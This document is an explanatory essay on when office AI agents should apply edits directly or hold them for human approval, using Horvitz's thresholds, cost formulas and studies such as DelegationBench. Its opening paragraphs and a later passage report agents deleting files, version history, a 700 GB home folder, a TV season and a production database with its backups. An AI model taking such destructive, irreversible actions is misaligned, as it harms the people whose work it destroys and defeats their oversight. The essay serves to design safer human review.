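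The account comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, so the details are hard to check, but the weakness it describes is real. The developer had a working copy and a version history, two of the protections recommended for agents, but the agent could reach both the originals and the history. Other users told him he should have kept a copy on a remote service. OneDrive and Google Drive already store an office file's history on the provider's servers, which is much safer. But Google lets a file's owner permanently delete its unnamed versions, so an agent with all the owner's permissions could delete them too.

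People without a proper backup can sometimes recover their work from other copies and records. An agent testing a safeguard against accidental deletion deleted the developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB home folder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he recovered most of it from Git, his session logs and other sources.

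In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The backup system also failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage.

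## Choosing a design for each edit

A program could choose a design for each edit. It could apply a spelling correction at once, because the manager can fix it at any time, and hold an email for approval, because version history does little good after the client has read it. The program would need a rule for telling the two kinds of edit apart, and the basic logic of such a rule dates from the 1990s.

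### Horvitz's thresholds for acting and asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that ran alongside the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to make an appointment from it. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment in her calendar. A patent Horvitz filed in April 1999 also distinguishes between an "automatic action" and a "suggested action with user approval".

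Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Suppose the agent finds a "3%" in one of the manager's files and has to decide whether to change it. The utilities might look like this:

| | She wants the change | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the figure | 1 | 0 |
| Agent asks her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.3 | 1 |

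These numbers are only an illustration, because the right ones depend on the user and the task. If g is the probability that she wants the change, the expected utility of making it is:

EU(change) = g × u(change, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(change, unwanted)

The same formula gives the expected utility of asking and of doing nothing, and the agent should pick whichever is highest. Two options are equally good when their expected utilities are equal. Solving for g gives a threshold:

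threshold = a / (a + b)

Here a is how much better the more cautious option is if she doesn't want the change, and b is how much better the bolder option is if she does. Between doing nothing and asking, a = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and b = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the threshold is 0.25. Between asking and changing the figure, a = 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and b = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the threshold is about 0.89. The agent should leave the figure alone if g is below 25%, ask if g is between 25% and about 89%, and change the figure if g is above that.

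The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the manager could easily reverse an unwanted change, that change's utility might be 0.6 instead of 0, and the agent could act once g passed 67%. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

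Horvitz also recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. An agent that wasn't sure about the discount could likewise change the price rise, leave the discount at 3% and mention the discount in its report.

This approach depends on how well the agent estimates its own uncertainty. An agent that has mistaken the discount for the price rise may put g at 95% and change the figure without asking. LookOut's users could also answer its question easily because they knew whether they wanted an appointment, whereas a manager judging a pending edit may well approve a wrong one. When LookOut did act, it left the appointment for the user to correct and save, so a bad guess was easy to fix. A rule for office agents has to allow for careless approvals and for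 mistakes that nobody notices.

### When approval is worth the time

The comparison needs six quantities. The values below are illustrative:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the edit is wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Catch rate at approval | 0.35 or 0.14 |
| c − s | Extra minutes per edit to approve it (c) rather than read about it in the report (s) | 0.45 |
| R | Minutes it costs to notice an error and restore the old text | 15 |
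| H | Harm if the error stays, in minutes | 600 |
| r | Chance that someone notices the error while the old text is still restorable | 0.8 |

The two values of d are roughly the catch rates of Tao's students and Anthropic's testers, neither of whom were checking office edits. The wrong discount costs the company £520 if the client pays early, which would equal the 600 minutes if the company values the manager's time at £52 an hour.

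If the agent applies a wrong edit, someone may notice it in time, at a cost of R, or nobody does and it costs H. The expected loss from an applied error is therefore:

L = rR + (1 − r)H

Under apply-then-report, each edit costs s minutes of reading plus an expected loss of pL. Under propose-and-accept, it costs c minutes, but the reviewer stops a share d of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p(1 − d)L. Approval is cheaper when

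c + p(1 − d)L < s + pL

which simplifies to

c − s < p × d × L

With the values in the table, L = 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 600 = 132 minutes. A reviewer who catches 35% of errors saves 0.02 × 0.35 × 132 ≈ 0.92 minutes per edit, about twice the time the approval takes. One who catches 14% saves only 0.37 minutes, so the approval isn't worth her time.

| Kind of error | r | H | L | Saved at d = 0.35 | Saved at d = 0.14 |
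|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, but people usually notice it | 0.8 | 600 | 132 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Cheap, and people usually notice it | 0.8 | 60 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Costly and hard to notice | 0.13 | 600 | 524 | 3.67 | 1.47 |
| In an email the agent has sent | 0 | 600 | 600 | 4.20 | 1.68 |

Approval is worthwhile wherever it saves more than 0.45 minutes. It wastes even the better reviewer's time when an error is quick to fix and people usually notice it. For a sent email, approval is worthwhile even at the lower catch rate, and would be even if the reviewer caught only 4% of the errors.

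An r of 0.8 may suit a chart that lands on top of a paragraph, but it is far too high for the discount. The earlier rough calculation for change reports, in which one user in five checked, gave an r of 0.13. At 0.13, approval is worth having for an expensive mistake even if the reviewer is careless.

Approval becomes less useful as agents make fewer errors. If p fell from 2% to 0.5%, the time approval saves on a serious but noticeable error would drop from 0.92 to 0.23 minutes at the higher catch rate. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. But for an email the agent has sent, approval would still save 1.05 minutes at the same catch rate.

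*Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, submitted forms, completed payments and sent messages as examples of actions whose effects may persist whatever the agent does next. Backups don't always help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of ways agents fail their users, includes a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

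### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject some correct edits, which the rule doesn't account for. If the manager wrongly rejected 1% of them and each took 15 minutes to notice and redo, that would add about 0.15 minutes per edit, a third of the time spent approving it. Tao's students rejected 19% of the sound suggestions, though many of those rejections were probably matters of taste.

Delaying an edit for approval can also lose money. If the manager forgets her pending price change, the company loses £485, or about 560 minutes at £52 an hour. For a job of five edits that are all costly but noticeable, approval saves her 5 × (0.92 − 0.45) ≈ 2.4 minutes. If she left one such job in 240 pending until the old terms had gone to the client, the loss would cancel all the time saved. A reminder when she attaches the proposal to an email might prevent that.

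The edits in a job also depend on each other, so choosing a design for each one separately can leave inconsistent files. It makes sense to choose one design for each set of linked edits. Suppose the 12 edits of the longer price change include one that goes to the client at once (L = 600) and 11 with an L of 24. Approving them all takes 12 × 0.45 = 5.4 extra minutes and saves 0.02 × 0.35 × (600 + 11 × 24) ≈ 6.0 minutes at the higher catch rate. The whole set is therefore worth approving, although 11 of the edits would not be worth approving separately.

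### If approval makes people stop checking

The rule also assumes that an error has the same chance of being noticed later whether or not someone approved it. That is doubtful, since people may check less carefully once someone has approved an edit. Call the chance after approval r₂, and let L₂ = r₂R + (1 − r₂)H. Approval then pays only when

c − s < p × [L − (1 − d)L₂]

For the costly but noticeable error, with a catch rate of 35%, r₂ has to fall only from 0.8 to about 0.74 before approval stops being worth the time. Below about 0.68, approval does more harm than good even if it takes no time, because the errors the reviewer misses do more damage than those she catches would have.

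*When Should Users Check?* gives some reason to expect a fall. Its model of how people supervise agents treats every step before a confirmed one as correct, so users search only the later steps for mistakes. If everyone in the company did that, r₂ would be zero, and the manager would have to catch about 82% of the wrong edits for approval to be worthwhile. The best catch rate in the studies described earlier was 60%.

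This problem doesn't arise with an email that has gone out, because r was already zero. Approval is therefore safest to recommend for actions that nobody can undo. For edits that people can still undo, a program could keep r from falling by recording how someone approved them. A note that the manager accepted the discount along with 29 other edits in one click would discourage colleagues from assuming that she had checked it.

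### Where to stop in a long job

Horvitz's thresholds cover a single decision. *When Should Users Check?* extends the idea to jobs with many steps, where an early mistake spoils what follows. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. For every possible stopping point, the paper's method adds up the time the user would spend checking, finding any mistake and redoing the work. It then picks the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

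In the trial, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the scheduled checks. The scheduled checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

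For the price change, that favours approval by stage, starting with the workbook. But the simulated agent got only 87.5% to 93% of its steps right, and a more accurate one would need fewer stops. The model also includes only time. The paper suggests that future versions include financial costs and other harm, with compulsory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems.

### Products that already mix the designs

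Copilot in Word normally edits in place, but according to Microsoft, it previews its edits to a shared document when it uses Work IQ. This exception fits the rule, because r is zero once a colleague has read something private. But it covers only part of the risk, since Copilot could still put a wrong discount into a shared contract without a preview when it isn't using Work IQ.

Mail agents often stop at a draft, which the user must send. Claude for Outlook, in beta when Anthropic announced it, fills in the recipients, subject and text of a reply in Outlook's compose pane, and opens calendar invitations in Outlook's own form. Nothing goes out until the user clicks send. She would have to do that anyway, so the only extra work in approving the message is reading it. She may still click out of habit, but when a message can't be recalled, catching even a few mistakes is worthwhile.

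Designers choose whether to include a draft step, and other tools leave it out. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced in July that its Microsoft 365 connector, which links Claude to a company's mail and files, could now send email as well as draft it. Sending is off until an administrator turns it on. A company that turns it on should decide separately whether the agent may email clients or only colleagues.

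In late October 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automated check by default in most Claude apps.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A designer could leave the choice to the agent, which can consider more about each edit than a fixed rule can. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well models make that choice. It has 156 short scenarios, such as cleaning up a downloads folder, in which the model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Forty-eight pairs of scenarios were meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much was at stake, whether anyone could undo it, or whether other people would see the result.

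The ten models responded very differently to the four features. The table shows how much less often they acted when the feature called for more caution:

| What changed | Fall in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not requested the action | 78 to 100 |
| Nobody could undo it | 17 to 63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 |
| Other people would see the result | −2 to 17 |

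The last row is a problem for office work because a mistake in a shared file can reach colleagues before anyone reverses it. The strong response to unrequested actions would not have protected the discount either, because the agent treated that change as one the manager had requested.

All ten models also asked less often when they did the work themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of the scenarios when it judged the action, but in only 4.2% when it carried out the same tasks with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear, but a model's answers about when it would ask are a poor guide to when it does.

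Written rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, and their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97% and 100%. This favours programs that state plainly which edits need approval over those that rely on the agent's judgement. However, the policies were simpler than those of a real office, and the scenarios were invented. The human judgements used for comparison came from three computer science students who often disagreed, and more than half of the scenario pairs on stakes and reversibility differed in more than the intended feature.

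The wording of the question also affects whether a model acts on approval. After receiving the answer "Yes, go ahead with that action", a model went ahead 97.5% of the time if it had asked a plain permission question, 65% if its question had offered an alternative, and 33% if its question had been about timing. If an agent asks, "Shall I update the contract now, or wait for the new address?", a yes doesn't make clear which option the user wants.

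### Whether switching confuses people

The main objection to mixing designs is that users may lose track of which edits have taken effect. For example, an agent might update the rate in the workbook, leave the new fee pending in the proposal and put the email in the drafts folder. If the manager remembers only that the agent "did the price change", she might send the email with a proposal that still shows the old fee. With a single design, she would at least know whether to expect finished files or changes to approve.

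No published experiment seems to have tested this with office edits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists related failures, including users not knowing in what capacity an agent is acting and errors that go unnoticed until they affect other people. In *When Should Users Check?*, some participants expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, but the agent often failed at it and the model correctly scheduled more. The paper warns that checks that clash with people's expectations may feel disruptive, which is evidence of annoyance rather than confusion about the state of a file.

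Confusion could matter even if it were rare. If the manager were wrong about the state of one edit in 50 and spent 15 minutes sorting it out each time, she would lose an average of 0.3 minutes per edit. That is most of the 0.47 minutes she gains by approving a costly but noticeable edit, after subtracting the time approval takes.

The best reply is to use the cost rule when designing the program, not while it is running. A program that recalculated p and r for every edit might hold a fee on Monday and apply a similar one on Tuesday, and nobody could predict which. A designer can instead work out the typical costs once and turn them into a few fixed categories:

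| Edit | Why | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling in a draft that only the manager uses | An error costs little | Apply and report |
| A new chart in her own workbook | She will see most errors and can restore the file | Apply and report |
| A price, date or bank detail in an agreed document | An error costs a lot and is hard to notice | Keep pending |
| Private data going into a shared document | Colleagues could read it at once | Preview outside the document |
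| A message to a client | Nobody can take it back | Leave as a draft |
| Deleting a file | It depends on whether the file stays recoverable | Apply if it goes to the recycle bin, otherwise ask |

People can learn these categories because they follow differences people already care about, such as whether a message has been sent. If a job contains linked edits from several categories, the program should handle them all under the rules of the most cautious one, so that the workbook doesn't change before the contract does. The change report can then list at the top which edits have taken effect, which are pending and which are still drafts.

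Users could also adjust when the software asks for approval, as they could in LookOut, but this doesn't guarantee that they will be careful. In Yan's study, participants who set their own rules later approved more of the unrequested actions than those who decided every time. An administrator might reasonably let the manager add categories that need approval but not remove the one for messages to clients.

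A single design wouldn't remove the confusion either, because a user who tires of approving every edit may switch to direct editing and later forget that she did.
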